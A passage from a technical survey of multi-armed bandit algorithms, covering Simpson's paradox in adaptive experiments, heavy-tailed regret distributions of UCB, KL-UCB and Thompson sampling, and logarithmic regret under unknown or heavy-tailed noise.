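A has the higher raw average although B is better every day. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because about 64% of A's visitors came on the better day, compared with 17% of B's. If visitors had been split evenly on both days, A would have averaged 30% and B 35%. A policy that ranks headlines by raw averages would now send even more visitors to A, and the few new observations of B would do little to correct the error.

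Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, note that a randomised trial avoids this problem by keeping each arm's probability constant, so that each day has the same expected weight in every arm's average. They studied experiments meant to choose one arm for later use, and simulated a week with 100 users a day and large differences between days. Standard Thompson sampling, which ignored the day, often failed to collect enough information to choose a good arm. It succeeded when they shuffled the days so that each user's day was random.

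UCB can fail even when it records the day and corrects for it. Qin and Russo tested a version that uses a statistical model with day effects to compute an upper confidence bound on each arm's average over the whole week. It often played only one arm on a given day. Their example with two days, two arms and no noise shows why. Nothing the policy does on the first day can reduce its uncertainty about the second day. One arm can therefore keep the higher bound throughout the first day, and the policy never tries the other arm that day. On the second day, it can no longer learn how that arm performed on the first. The expected loss from the final choice stays above a fixed positive number, however many rounds each day contains.

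Their alternative, deconfounded Thompson sampling, plays each arm with the probability that it has the best average over the whole period, given the data and the model. While the best arm remains uncertain, the algorithm keeps trying both. In the week-long simulation, it chose a nearly optimal arm at the end and lost less reward along the way than an even split did. It needs a prior that describes plausible day effects, and Qin and Russo acknowledge that choosing one is delicate. The cause of the variation need not be known, because the model can use the time of each play as its only record of conditions. The prior must then describe how rewards tend to drift over time.

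*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) reports marketing tests on deployed systems at Amazon. Thompson sampling chose the messages for half of the traffic. A second policy divided the other half evenly among the messages still under consideration and dropped a message once it was clearly worse than another.

In one test with four messages, the second policy eliminated message 1 after two weeks, but Thompson sampling was giving that message nearly all of its traffic by the end. All the messages began performing better around day 30, when Thompson sampling was already favouring message 1. The improvement therefore raised message 1's average, while the others kept low averages from earlier days. In another test, Thompson sampling gave most of its traffic to the message with the lowest estimated performance in the evenly split half. The differences between messages were small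 and the two halves earned about the same, but a standard significance test on the Thompson sampling data would have identified that message as a winner midway through.

These tests used Thompson sampling, so they are only indirect evidence about UCB1. The same mechanism should affect UCB1, which also ranks arms by raw averages and shifts its plays in response. It is less clear how often the mechanism causes such failures, because Fiez and colleagues ran dozens of tests but reported only selected ones in detail. In an offline simulation based on a past experiment, where one arm was best every day, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of the policies they compared.

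Fiez and colleagues correct the averages by dividing each reward by the probability with which the policy chose that arm. In the headline example, A's corrected total is $100/0.5+360/0.9=600$ clicks and B's is $125/0.5+45/0.1=700$. These are the clicks each headline would have received from all 2,000 visitors. The correction adds noise, because each Tuesday click on B counts ten times. It also requires random choices with known, positive probabilities, so it can't be used with UCB1, where past rewards determine the next arm except when there are ties.

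The elimination policy limits the noise by splitting traffic evenly among the remaining arms. Its guarantee assumes that the same arm has the highest cumulative reward at the end of every day, with each arm's total computed as if it had received all the traffic. Fiez and colleagues found that differences between messages were much steadier than the daily click rates, which makes the assumption reasonable for many of their tests. But the policy may permanently drop a message that starts badly and would have become the best a month later.

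## 2009 to 2023: rare runs with very large regret, and rewards noisier than assumed

UCB1's logarithmic bound applies to $R_T$, the regret averaged over many runs, but a hospital or a website usually runs an experiment once. The regret of a single run is each arm's gap times the number of times that arm was played, summed over the arms. A mean regret of 30 could come from runs that all have regret near 30, or from runs that almost all have regret 20 while one in 10,000 has regret 100,000. The bound allows both, even when the reward distributions never change.

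### Two kinds of run

*Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments* (Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, 2007) gave the first analysis of how regret varies between runs of UCB policies. With two arms, the distribution of regret usually has two peaks, one at order $\ln T$ and the other at order $\Delta T$. The second peak comes from runs in which the policy plays the worse arm for most of the horizon. The probability of such a run falls only as a power of $T$.

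The second peak exists whenever the best arm can return a reward below the second-best arm's mean. The running example, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, meets this condition, since arm 1 sometimes returns 0. More exploration makes the second peak smaller but raises the mean regret. In the 2009 journal version, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, Audibert and his co-authors concluded that UCB policies might not suit a risk-averse decision maker.

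### The advantage of knowing the horizon

Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies*, state the 2009 bounds for UCB1 precisely. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest positive gap. For a large enough constant $C$, the probability that regret exceeds $C\ln T/\Delta$ is at most of order $1/(\ln T)^3$. On most problems, this probability is also at least some power of $1/\ln T$. Increasing $T$ from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles $\ln T$, which divides the upper bound by only eight.

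The probability falls so slowly because the threshold is low. UCB1 can exceed it by rarely playing the best arm for a number of rounds proportional to $\ln T$ near the start of the run. By then the best arm may have had only about $\ln\ln T$ plays. The chance that so few rewards are all misleading is exponentially small in $\ln\ln T$, so it is a power of $1/\ln T$.

Replacing $\ln t$ in UCB1's bonus with $\ln T$ makes the policy explore much more at the start and reduces the probability of regret above order $\ln T$ to order $1/T$. Salomon and Audibert proved that a policy has to know the horizon $T$ to achieve this for all rewards between 0 and 1. Without the horizon, no policy can make the probability fall faster than every power of $1/\ln T$. This limit doesn't apply if the learner knows the best mean, and for that case they constructed a policy for which the probability falls like a power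 of $1/T$ at every horizon.

In Salomon and Audibert's simulations, with 100,000 runs per policy, knowing the horizon helped only slightly. The size of the bonus, which they wrote as $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/n_a}$, mattered more. UCB1 has $\rho=2$. Raising $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.5 could greatly reduce the high quantiles of regret on hard problems, but could increase them a lot on easy ones.

### A tail that falls like 1/x

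These results left open how often regret is very large and whether a better policy could avoid it. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) answered both questions for policies that attain the Lai–Robbins constant on every problem in a one-parameter exponential family. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling are the best-known such policies.

Let $N_2(T)$ be the number of plays of the second-best arm. For normal rewards, and for most other continuous rewards in such families, Fan and Glynn proved that

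$$P(N_2(T)>x)\approx\frac1x$$

for all $x$ from any fixed small power of $T$ up to nearly $T$. The sign $\approx$ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio tending to 1. The result therefore fixes the power of $x$ but not constants or logarithmic factors.

Suppose two arms have normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.1 between their means. Over a million rounds, an earlier theorem by Fan and Glynn gives a typical run a regret of about 276, with a standard deviation of about 105. Going by the $1/x$ tail, roughly one run in 500,000 plays the inferior arm in more than half of the rounds and has a regret above 50,000. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, that regret would be more than 470 standard deviations above the mean.

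A policy tuned for the smallest possible mean regret has about the heaviest tail that logarithmic mean regret allows. If the probability of playing the inferior arm in most rounds fell like $T^{-0.9}$, those runs alone would add order $T^{0.1}$ to the mean regret, which would then grow faster than $\log T$.

The heavy tail also explains why Han, Khamaru and Zhang's regret formula in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* requires a minimum bonus. With a somewhat smaller bonus, typical runs still follow the formula, but a few runs with very large regret raise the average.

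### How a policy comes to neglect the best arm

In their proof, Fan and Glynn compare the true problem with an altered one in which the best arm becomes the worst. For example, there may be two arms with normal rewards and standard deviation 1, where arm 1 is best in the true problem but has a mean $d$ below arm 2's in the altered one. In the altered problem, a policy that attains the Lai–Robbins constant plays arm 1 about $2\ln T/d^2$ times and arm 2 in the remaining rounds.

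In the true problem, arm 1 is better by $\Delta$. The policy will still behave as it does in the altered problem if arm 1's first $2\ln T/d^2$ rewards happen to be as low as they would be there. Typical rewards from the altered arm are less likely in the true problem, on average by a factor of $e^{-(d+\Delta)^2/2}$ per play. Multiplying these factors over all the plays gives a probability of about

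$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d+\Delta)^2}{2}\cdot\frac{2\ln T}{d^2}\right)=T^{-(1+\Delta/d)^2}.$$

This technique is called a change of measure because it computes a probability in one problem from events that are typical in another. Every value of $d$ gives a lower bound on the probability of neglect. The table uses a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds.

| Arm 1's average falls below arm 2's mean by | Plays of arm 1 | Power of $T$ | Rough probability |
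|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,763 | −4 | $10^{-24}$ |
| 0.5 | 111 | −1.44 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| 1 | 28 | −1.21 | $5\times10^{-8}$ |
| 5 | 1 | −1.04 | $6\times10^{-7}$ |

The power approaches −1 as $d$ grows, so arm 1 is most likely to be neglected because of a few very low rewards, and least likely because of many slightly low ones. The policy stops pulling arm 1 after very little data and doesn't try it again until most of the run has passed.

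The opposite error, overrating arm 2 for most of the run, is far less likely. Because the policy keeps playing arm 2, the error can last only if that arm gives unusually high rewards over order $T$ rounds, which has a probability exponentially small in $T$. Fan and Glynn also proved that when an inferior arm has been played very many times, its average is almost certainly close to its true mean. The error in a run with very large regret therefore lies in the average of an arm that the policy played only a few times before it stopped playing it.

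With more than two arms, the second-best arm determines the tail of the regret distribution. The third-best arm gets most of the plays only if the policy rarely plays either of the two better arms, and for normal rewards the probability that this arm gets more than $x$ plays falls like $1/x^2$.

Reversing the argument gives another proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. If a policy played arm 1 noticeably fewer than $2\ln T/d^2$ times in the altered problem, then for a small enough gap the probability of neglecting arm 1 in the true problem would fall more slowly than $1/T$. Mean regret would then grow as a power of $T$, so the policy would not be consistent.

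### Coins have a lighter tail

A coin's rewards cannot fall below 0, so the worst start it can have is a run of zeros. If arm 1 of the running example returns 0 on each of its first $m$ plays, its KL-UCB index, without the $\ln\ln t$ term, is $1-t^{-1/m}$. This index reaches arm 2's mean of 0.8 at round $5^m$. Leaving aside arm 2's own bonus, the policy therefore does not play arm 1 again until about that round.

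The probability of $m$ zeros is $10^{-m}$. For a horizon of $T=5^m$, this equals $T^{-\ln10/\ln5}$, or about $T^{-1.43}$. Fan and Glynn proved that this is the correct power for KL-UCB. For any two coins with success probabilities $\mu_1>\mu_2$, the tail falls like $x^{-\kappa}$ with

$$\kappa=\frac{\ln(1-\mu_1)}{\ln(1-\mu_2)}.$$

As the coins become more alike, $\kappa$ approaches 1. With success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.89 it is 1.04, so coins offer almost no protection against very large regret when the gap is small. Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB on three pairs of coins. The weaker coin always had a success probability of 0.4, and the better one had 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525. Over horizons of 3,400 to 10,000 rounds, the tails approached the predicted powers of 1.26, 1.36 and 1.46.

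### Variance and other higher moments

A risk-averse user might want to limit the average of squared regret, which gives large losses more weight. Fan and Glynn proved that, for the policies with a $1/x$ tail, the average of $N_2(T)^{1+\delta}$ grows at least roughly as fast as $T^\delta$ for every $\delta>0$. With $\delta=1$, the average square grows about as fast as $T$. The standard deviation of regret therefore grows like $\sqrt T$, although the spread of typical runs grows only like $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

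A standard deviation estimated from a simulation can therefore be far too small. In the normal example, a run that plays the inferior arm in nearly all of a million rounds has a regret close to 100,000. If one run in a million does this, such runs add only 0.1 to the mean regret but about 10,000 to the mean squared regret, nearly as much as the variance of the typical runs. An experiment with 1,000 runs would almost never include one.

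### When rewards are noisier than the policy assumes

Because the tail is already as heavy as a logarithmic mean allows, underestimating the noise makes the mean grow as a power of $T$. Suppose that a policy assumes normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. For KL-UCB with two arms, Fan and Glynn proved that

$$P(N_2(T)>x)\approx x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

The policy's rule for giving up on arm 1 treats large deviations as rarer than they are. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls like $x^{-1/2}$, and mean regret grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt T$. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, mean regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{3/4}$. The same result holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

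These rates, unlike impossibility results for whole classes of noise, apply to every two-armed problem with normal rewards and a unique best arm, however large the gap. In Fan and Glynn's general formula, the noise of the better arms determines the tail, so extra noise in the worst arm does not change the power of $x$.

How much this matters depends on the size of the error and the horizon. If the true variance is 10% above the assumed one, the lower bound grows like $T^{0.09}$, which is only 3.5 at a million rounds. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the bound grows like $\sqrt T$, but the extra regret can still take a long time to appear. With an assumed variance of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the policy plays the inferior arm about $200\ln T$ times in typical runs. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt T$ exceeds that number only after about 10 million rounds. With a gap of 1, the number of plays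 falls to about $2\ln T$, and $\sqrt T$ exceeds it within 100 rounds.

Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with an assumed variance of 1, a gap of 0.1 and true variances from 1 to 4. They measured how often the inferior arm received at least 80% of the plays, and the frequencies approached the predicted powers of $T$. For 10,000 rounds and a true variance of 2, the predicted frequency is roughly one run in 100, compared with one in 10,000 when the assumed variance is correct.

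### Serial correlation

A policy can also fail when it has the right variance but successive rewards are correlated. Fan and Glynn considered normal rewards in which each reward is partly a continuation of the arm's previous one, with correlation $\beta$ between them. An arm's rewards advance only when the policy plays it. For KL-UCB with the correct variance, they proved that the tail is at least as heavy as

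$$x^{-(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the power is −1/3, so mean regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{2/3}$. This happens because bad rewards come in spells, and a spell gives less new information than the same number of independent rewards. At $\beta=0.5$, the average of many rewards has three times the variance it would have under independence, so the policy in effect assumes a third of the true variance. With a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 1, $T^{2/3}$ exceeds the usual $200\ln T$ plays after about 110,000 rounds.

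In simulations with correlations from 0 to 0.9, the frequency of runs with very large regret approached the power law in the lower bound. This suggests that the bound is tight, although Fan and Glynn did not prove a matching upper bound for these rewards.

For rewards of 0 and 1, they calculated exact powers. In the example below, the best arm always has a long-run mean of 0.8, and the second-best arm has a mean of 0.7. The best arm's next reward depends on its last one.

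| Chance of a 1 after a 0 | Chance of a 1 after a 1 | Correlation | Power of $x$ in KL-UCB's tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.125 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 | −0.58 |

A correlation of 0.125 removes all the extra protection that coin-flip rewards have compared with normal rewards. At 0.25, mean regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{0.24}$. Correlations of this size are plausible when an arm's performance drifts, for instance if a recommendation reaches similar users for a while.

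### Exploring more to make disasters rarer

Fan and Glynn make very large regret less likely by dividing the KL divergence in the index by $1+b$ for some $b>0$, so the policy needs more evidence before it abandons an arm. For normal rewards, this multiplies the bonus by $\sqrt{1+b}$ and the number of plays of each inferior arm by $1+b$. The tail of the regret distribution then falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$.

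With $b=1$ in the normal example above, mean regret grows like $40\ln T$ instead of $20\ln T$, so at a million rounds it is about 553 instead of 276. But the probability of neglecting the best arm for most of the run falls from roughly $10^{-6}$ to roughly $10^{-12}$.

Fan and Glynn proved that no policy can get this protection across a whole class of problems with less exploration. If the probability of a disastrous run falls at least as fast as $T^{-(1+b)}$ on every problem in the class, the policy must play each inferior arm at least about $(1+b)$ times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. The proof uses the same reversed change of measure, but replaces the consistency assumption with the stricter limit on the probability of disastrous runs.

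The extra exploration also protects against underestimating the noise. If the policy assumes a variance of $\sigma^2$, its mean regret stays logarithmic as long as the rewards are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter at most $(1+b)\sigma^2$. The user can choose $b$ to cover the largest plausible error in the assumed variance. Fan and Glynn proved a similar guarantee for rewards that take finitely many values and depend on the arm's previous reward, provided the correlation is limited.

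Simulations over 7,000 rounds with normal rewards matched the predicted powers for $b$ between 0 and 0.75. Fan and Glynn had no proof that the repair works for correlated normal rewards, but they simulated it over 10,000 rounds with correlations up to 0.45, setting $1+b$ to $1.1(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$. The tails fell slightly faster than $x^{-1.1}$, as intended. At a correlation of 0.45, this required 2.9 times the usual exploration.

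### Giving up logarithmic regret for a lighter tail

With any fixed $b$, the probability of very large regret still falls only as a power of $T$. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) asked what would make this probability fall exponentially. They had shown in 2022 that no consistent policy can achieve this, but that a policy with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt T$ can if it gives up logarithmic regret on fixed problems.

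The 2023 paper gives the full trade-off. Suppose that a policy's mean regret on each fixed problem may grow like $T^\beta$, where $\beta$ now denotes a growth rate. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the smallest achievable probability of a regret above $x$ is

$$e^{-T^\beta}\ \text{if the policy knows } T,\qquad e^{-x^\beta}\ \text{if it does not.}$$

Here $x$ must be at least of order $T^\beta$. Simchi-Levi and colleagues built policies that reach both rates by adjusting the bonus. These policies do not require the noise level $\sigma$ as an input, although knowing it improves the constants.

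After a million rounds with $\beta=1/2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, mean regret is about 1,000. The probability that regret exceeds 10,000 is about $e^{-1000}$ with a known horizon and $e^{-100}$ with an unknown one. Few applications benefit from probabilities this small. If the noise assumption holds, doubling the exploration of a logarithmic policy reduces the risk to about $10^{-12}$ at this horizon, with much lower mean regret. The stronger protection makes more sense when the noise level is very uncertain.

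Knowing the horizon no longer helps when we consider, for each $T$, the problem on which regret of a fixed fraction of $T$ is most likely. The probability of such regret then decays as $e^{-T^\beta}$ with or without a known horizon, again up to logarithmic factors.

### UCB1's safety margin

UCB1's coefficient of $\ln T$ is far above the Lai–Robbins constant, and Fan and Glynn's results imply that this excess is useful. The derivation below uses their theorems, but they do not carry it out for UCB1.

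UCB1 uses the index for normal rewards with variance 1, but rewards between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian with a variance parameter of 1/4. UCB1 therefore explores four times as much as it needs to for the noisiest rewards in this range, which corresponds to $1+b=4$. The tail of its regret distribution falls at least as fast as $x^{-4}$ on every problem with independent rewards between 0 and 1.

On a particular problem it can fall faster. For the 0.9/0.8 coins and a policy with assumed variance $v$, Fan and Glynn's general formula gives the power

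$$\kappa=\min_{0\le z<0.8}\frac{2v\,\mathrm{kl}(z,0.9)}{(0.8-z)^2}.$$

The minimum lies near $z=0.04$, which again means arm 1's early rewards are almost all zeros. The table compares UCB1 with KL-UCB and with the narrower bonus $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n_a)}$. The last column gives the rough probability that arm 2 receives more than 100,000 of a million plays.

| Policy | Assumed variance | Mean regret | Tail | Rough probability |
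|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | that of a coin | $2.25\ln T$ | $x^{-1.43}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| UCB with narrower bonus | 1/4 | $5\ln T$ | $x^{-1.77}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| UCB1 | 1 | $20\ln T$ | $x^{-7.1}$ | $10^{-35}$ |

On this problem, UCB1's margin is not worthwhile if the assumptions hold. A loss of 10,000 with probability $10^{-7}$ adds 0.001 to KL-UCB's mean regret, while UCB1's larger constant adds about 245 at a million rounds. The margin becomes useful when rewards are noisier or more correlated than expected. For normal rewards with variance 1/4 and correlation $\beta$ between successive rewards, UCB1's tail is at least as heavy as $x^{-4(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, so its regret cannot be logarithmic once $\beta$ exceeds 0.6. A policy that assumes a variance of 1/4 loses logarithmic regret at any positive correlation.

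The margin shrinks if the user does not scale rewards to between 0 and 1. With rewards between 0 and $B$, the largest possible variance is $B^2/4$, so the guaranteed power is only $4/B^2$. At $B=2$ the margin is gone. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011) proved in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* that, for a policy with bonus $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/n_a}$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case growth rate of mean regret on fixed problems is about $T^{1-2\rho}$ when $\rho<1/2$. Dividing unscaled rewards by $B$ turns UCB1 into such a policy with $\rho=2/B^2$, so when $B>2$ its mean regret can grow like $T^{1-4/B^2}$. For $B=5$ this is $T^{0.84}$.

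In the running example, suppose that the coins pay 5 instead of 1. In 8% of runs, arm 1 fails on its first play and arm 2 succeeds. With scaled rewards, UCB1 would then return to arm 1 by round 7. Without scaling, it returns only when arm 1's index, $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, reaches arm 2's average of about 4 plus a small bonus, at about round 3,900. If the coins pay 10, the index has to reach 8, which takes more than $10^{13}$ rounds. UCB1 then does no better in these runs than the greedy policy.

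The tail depends on the actual noise of the best arm, so a wide range of possible rewards does not cause this failure by itself. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 5 but are rarely far from their mean, the usual bonus may be large enough. This may be why an assumed range of 1 worked better on the film ratings of Izri and colleagues. Assuming a smaller range for this reason can be sensible, but the 2002 theorem no longer applies, and the choice relies on an estimate of how noisy the best arm can be.

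## 2013 to 2023: whether logarithmic regret is possible when the noise scale is unknown

UCB1 requires a known reward range, and a policy tuned for too little noise can have regret that grows as a power of $T$. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proved that no policy can learn the noise scale from the rewards and keep logarithmic regret for all bounded rewards.

### Heavy tails with a known moment bound

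Logarithmic regret does not require bounded or sub-Gaussian rewards, provided the learner knows some limit on their spread. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, assume only that every arm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|X-\mu_a|^{1+\varepsilon}\right]\le v$$

for a known $v$ and a known $\varepsilon$ above 0 and at most 1. At $\varepsilon=1$ this limits the variance. Smaller values allow an infinite variance, with rare extreme rewards that dominate the total.

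The plain average is too unreliable for such rewards. When the variance is 1, the probability that an average of $n$ rewards exceeds the true mean by at least $x$ can be of order $1/(nx^2)$. Keeping that probability at $1/T$ takes a number of plays proportional to $T$, whereas a multiple of $\ln T$ is enough when Hoeffding's inequality applies. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use more robust estimates of the mean.

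The truncated mean counts a reward as zero if its absolute value exceeds a threshold. For the $j$-th reward from an arm, the threshold is $(uj/\ln(1/\delta))^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $u$ is a known upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[|X|^{1+\varepsilon}]$ and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. The threshold rises with $j$ to balance the risk of discarding too much genuine reward against the risk of letting a single outlier dominate the mean. Because the truncation is centred on zero, adding 100 to every reward can change the policy's choices.

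The median of means avoids this dependence on zero. It divides an arm's rewards into about $8\ln(1/\delta)$ equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The margin of error is wide enough that each block's average exceeds the true mean by more than the margin with probability at most 1/4. The median is too high only if at least half of the block averages are, which has probability at most $\delta$. For a variance of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the paper's bounds require 3 million plays for the plain average and about 180,000 for the median of means when $\delta$ is one in 10,000. When $\delta$ is one in 100 million, they require 30 billion and about 360,000.

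Robust UCB adds to either estimate the bonus

$$v^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\left(\frac{2c\ln t}{n_a}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

where $c$ depends on the estimate and $u$ replaces $v$ for the truncated mean. Setting the bonus equal to the gap and solving for $n_a$ gives a regret of order $(v/\Delta_a)^{1/\varepsilon}\ln T$ per inferior arm. With finite variance this is the familiar $\ln T/\Delta_a$. At $\varepsilon=1/2$ it grows like $\ln T/\Delta_a^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the regret. Bubeck and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on the gap and $T$. Their upper bound has the right rate but its printed constants are too small, because the proof needs the gap to cover two bonuses and allows for only one.

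The median of means itself uses neither $v$ nor $\varepsilon$, but the bonus contains both, so the user still has to supply them.

### A rare jackpot can make a bad arm best

Suppose that arm 2 of the running example gives a reward of 200.8 with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean rises from 0.8 to 1.0, so it is now better than arm 1. Until the first reward of 200.8, the learner sees the same kind of rewards as in the original problem.

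A policy that follows the Lai–Robbins formula plays arm 2 about 311 times in a million rounds of the original problem. In the altered problem, 311 plays all miss the jackpot with probability $0.999^{311}$, or about 73%. In those runs the policy behaves as it would in the original problem and plays arm 1 in almost every round, losing 0.1 each time. Its expected regret in the altered problem is therefore at least about 73,000.

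More generally, suppose the jackpot has probability $p$ and value $0.8+0.2/p$, which keeps the mean at 1.0. If a policy plays arm 2 an average of $c\ln T$ times in the original problem, it misses the jackpot in the altered problem with probability at least about $T^{-cp}$, so its regret there grows at least like $T^{1-cp}$. For any $c$, the exponent $1-cp$ is close to 1 when $p$ is small enough. A policy with logarithmic regret on the original pair of coins is therefore not consistent over all bounded rewards.

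If a policy is consistent over all sub-Gaussian rewards of unknown scale, then $R_T/\ln T$ tends to infinity on every problem with an inferior arm. Lattimore (2017) stated this result in *A Scale Free Algorithm for Stochastic Bandits with Bounded Kurtosis* and omitted the proof as standard. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, proved it for this class and three others: all bounded rewards, all subexponential rewards (whose tails may be somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian tails), and all rewards with a finite moment of some order above 1.

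The proof uses the infimum of KL divergences over the class, which is the denominator in the general lower bound on regret. The divergence between arm 2 and its altered version is $\ln(1/(1-p))$, which tends to 0 as $p$ does, so the infimum is zero. The theorem applies even when every actual reward is 0 or 1, because a learner who does not know the range cannot rule out the jackpot. Estimating the range from the data does not help, because the largest reward seen is still 1 until the jackpot appears.

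### Assumptions that rule out hidden jackpots

Knowing the lower end of the range does not help, because the jackpot leaves it unchanged. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, point out that knowing the upper end is enough. If no reward can exceed 1, a rare event cannot raise arm 2's mean from 0.8 to 0.9, because rewards of 1 would have to replace its usual rewards at least half the time. An unseen large loss could only make an inferior arm worse. An earlier policy by Honda and Takemura has logarithmic regret for rewards with a known upper end and no known lower end. A learner who minimises delays can use this result, since the reward is the negative of the delay and never exceeds zero, but a learner who maximises sales with no known limit cannot.

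Logarithmic regret is also possible if the rewards belong to a sufficiently narrow family. Hadiji and Stoltz note that Cowan and Katehakis achieved it for uniform distributions over unknown intervals. A uniform distribution spreads its probability evenly, so it cannot combine mostly small rewards with a rare, very large one. Suppose an arm's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the best mean is 0.6. An alternative uniform distribution that allows all the observed rewards and has a mean above 0.6 must extend past 1.2, which lowers its density between 0 and 1 by a factor of 1.2. The divergence is $\ln 1.2$, so about $5.5\ln T$ plays of the arm are enough. Normal rewards with unknown variance are another such family.

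Lattimore replaces a specific family with a known limit $\kappa$ on the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis does not change when all rewards are multiplied by a constant. It is 3 for normal rewards, 3.25 for arm 2 and 8.1 for arm 1, but about 990 for the altered arm 2. Using medians of means for both the mean and the variance, his policy has regret of order

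$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\Delta_a\left(\kappa-1+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\Delta_a^2}\right)\ln T.$$

The term $\kappa-1$ accounts for the rare, large rewards that the limit on kurtosis still allows. Hadiji and Stoltz object that bounded rewards can have arbitrarily high kurtosis. If the reward is a click on an advertisement with a click rate of 1%, its kurtosis is 98, so a safe limit may be hard to choose.

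### R-UCB: slightly more than logarithmic regret

A learner without any such assumption can still come close to logarithmic regret. Ashutosh and colleagues propose R-UCB, which uses the bonus

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(t)\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $f$ grows without limit but more slowly than every positive power of $t$. For sub-Gaussian rewards with scale $\sigma$, the bonus is wide enough for their proof once $f(t)$ reaches $8\sigma^2$. After a waiting time that depends on the problem, the regret is at most

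$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{4f(T)\ln T}{\Delta_a}+4\Delta_a\right).$$

Lattimore described the same repair in a 2017 remark and warned that the asymptotic result hides large constants. The table gives the round at which $f(t)$ reaches $8\sigma^2$. The last column gives the regret bound for two arms with a gap of 0.1, if the guarantee has started by then.

| $f(t)$ | $\sigma=1/2$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ | Bound at a million rounds |
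|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln\ln t$ | 1,619 | over $10^{1294}$ | a number with 34 trillion digits | 1,450 |
| $\ln t$ | 8 | 2,981 | $8\times10^{13}$ | 7,600 |
| $(\ln t)^2$ | 5 | 17 | 287 | 105,000 |

The wait is short with $(\ln t)^2$, but the bound exceeds the 100,000 the learner would lose by always playing the worse arm. Using $\ln\ln t$ makes the bound much lower, but even a scale of 1 then makes the wait longer than any experiment.

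A rough guess at the noise scale helps more than a clever choice of $f$. Ashutosh and colleagues suggest $f(t)=8\sigma_0^2+h(t)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the guess and $h$ grows slowly. The bonus is wide enough from the start if the guess is high enough, and the policy is still consistent if it is too low. They tested this on two normal arms with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 10. Over 200 runs, $512+\ln t$, based on a guess of 8, had lower regret than $\ln t$ alone, which supports using prior information. But a standard deviation of 10 requires a value of 800, which $512+\ln t$ reaches only after about $10^{125}$ rounds, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

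For heavy tails, a second version called R-UCB-G discards rewards larger than $f(t)$. Its guarantee holds only once $2/\ln f(t)$ is smaller than every positive gap. If the smallest positive gap is 0.1, $f(t)$ must exceed $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Even with $f(t)=(\ln t)^2$, the number of rounds needed to reach that value has more than 9,500 digits.

### The cost in worst-case regret

When the range is known, UCB1 has both logarithmic regret on each fixed problem and worst-case regret close to $\sqrt T$. Hadiji and Stoltz proved that a learner who does not know the range has to trade one against the other. Suppose a policy guarantees a regret of at most $\Phi(T)$ times the width of the range on every bounded problem, where $\Phi(T)/T$ tends to zero. Then its regret on each fixed problem is eventually at least of order

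$$\frac{T}{\Phi(T)}\sum_a\Delta_a.$$

This rate comes from the need to check for jackpots. To make an inferior arm best by $\Delta$, a jackpot of probability $p$ must be worth about $2\Delta/p$. A policy that misses it has regret of about $\Delta T$, but the guarantee allows only about $(2\Delta/p)\Phi(T)$. The policy must therefore find every jackpot with $p$ above order $\Phi(T)/T$, which takes order $T/\Phi(T)$ plays of each inferior arm, even when there is no jackpot.

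A policy with a worst-case rate of $\sqrt T$ must therefore have regret of order $\sqrt T$ on fixed problems, while a policy with nearly logarithmic regret on fixed problems, such as R-UCB, must have a worst-case rate close to $T$. Hadiji and Stoltz's randomised policy, AHB, attains rates of $T^\alpha$ in the worst case and $T^{1-\alpha}$ on fixed problems, for any $\alpha \in [1/2, 1)$. AHB is more likely to choose arms with higher estimated total rewards, and it adds uniform exploration at a rate proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. In the running example with $\alpha=1/2$, this exploration alone adds about 186 to the regret over a million rounds, and ten times as much over 100 million.

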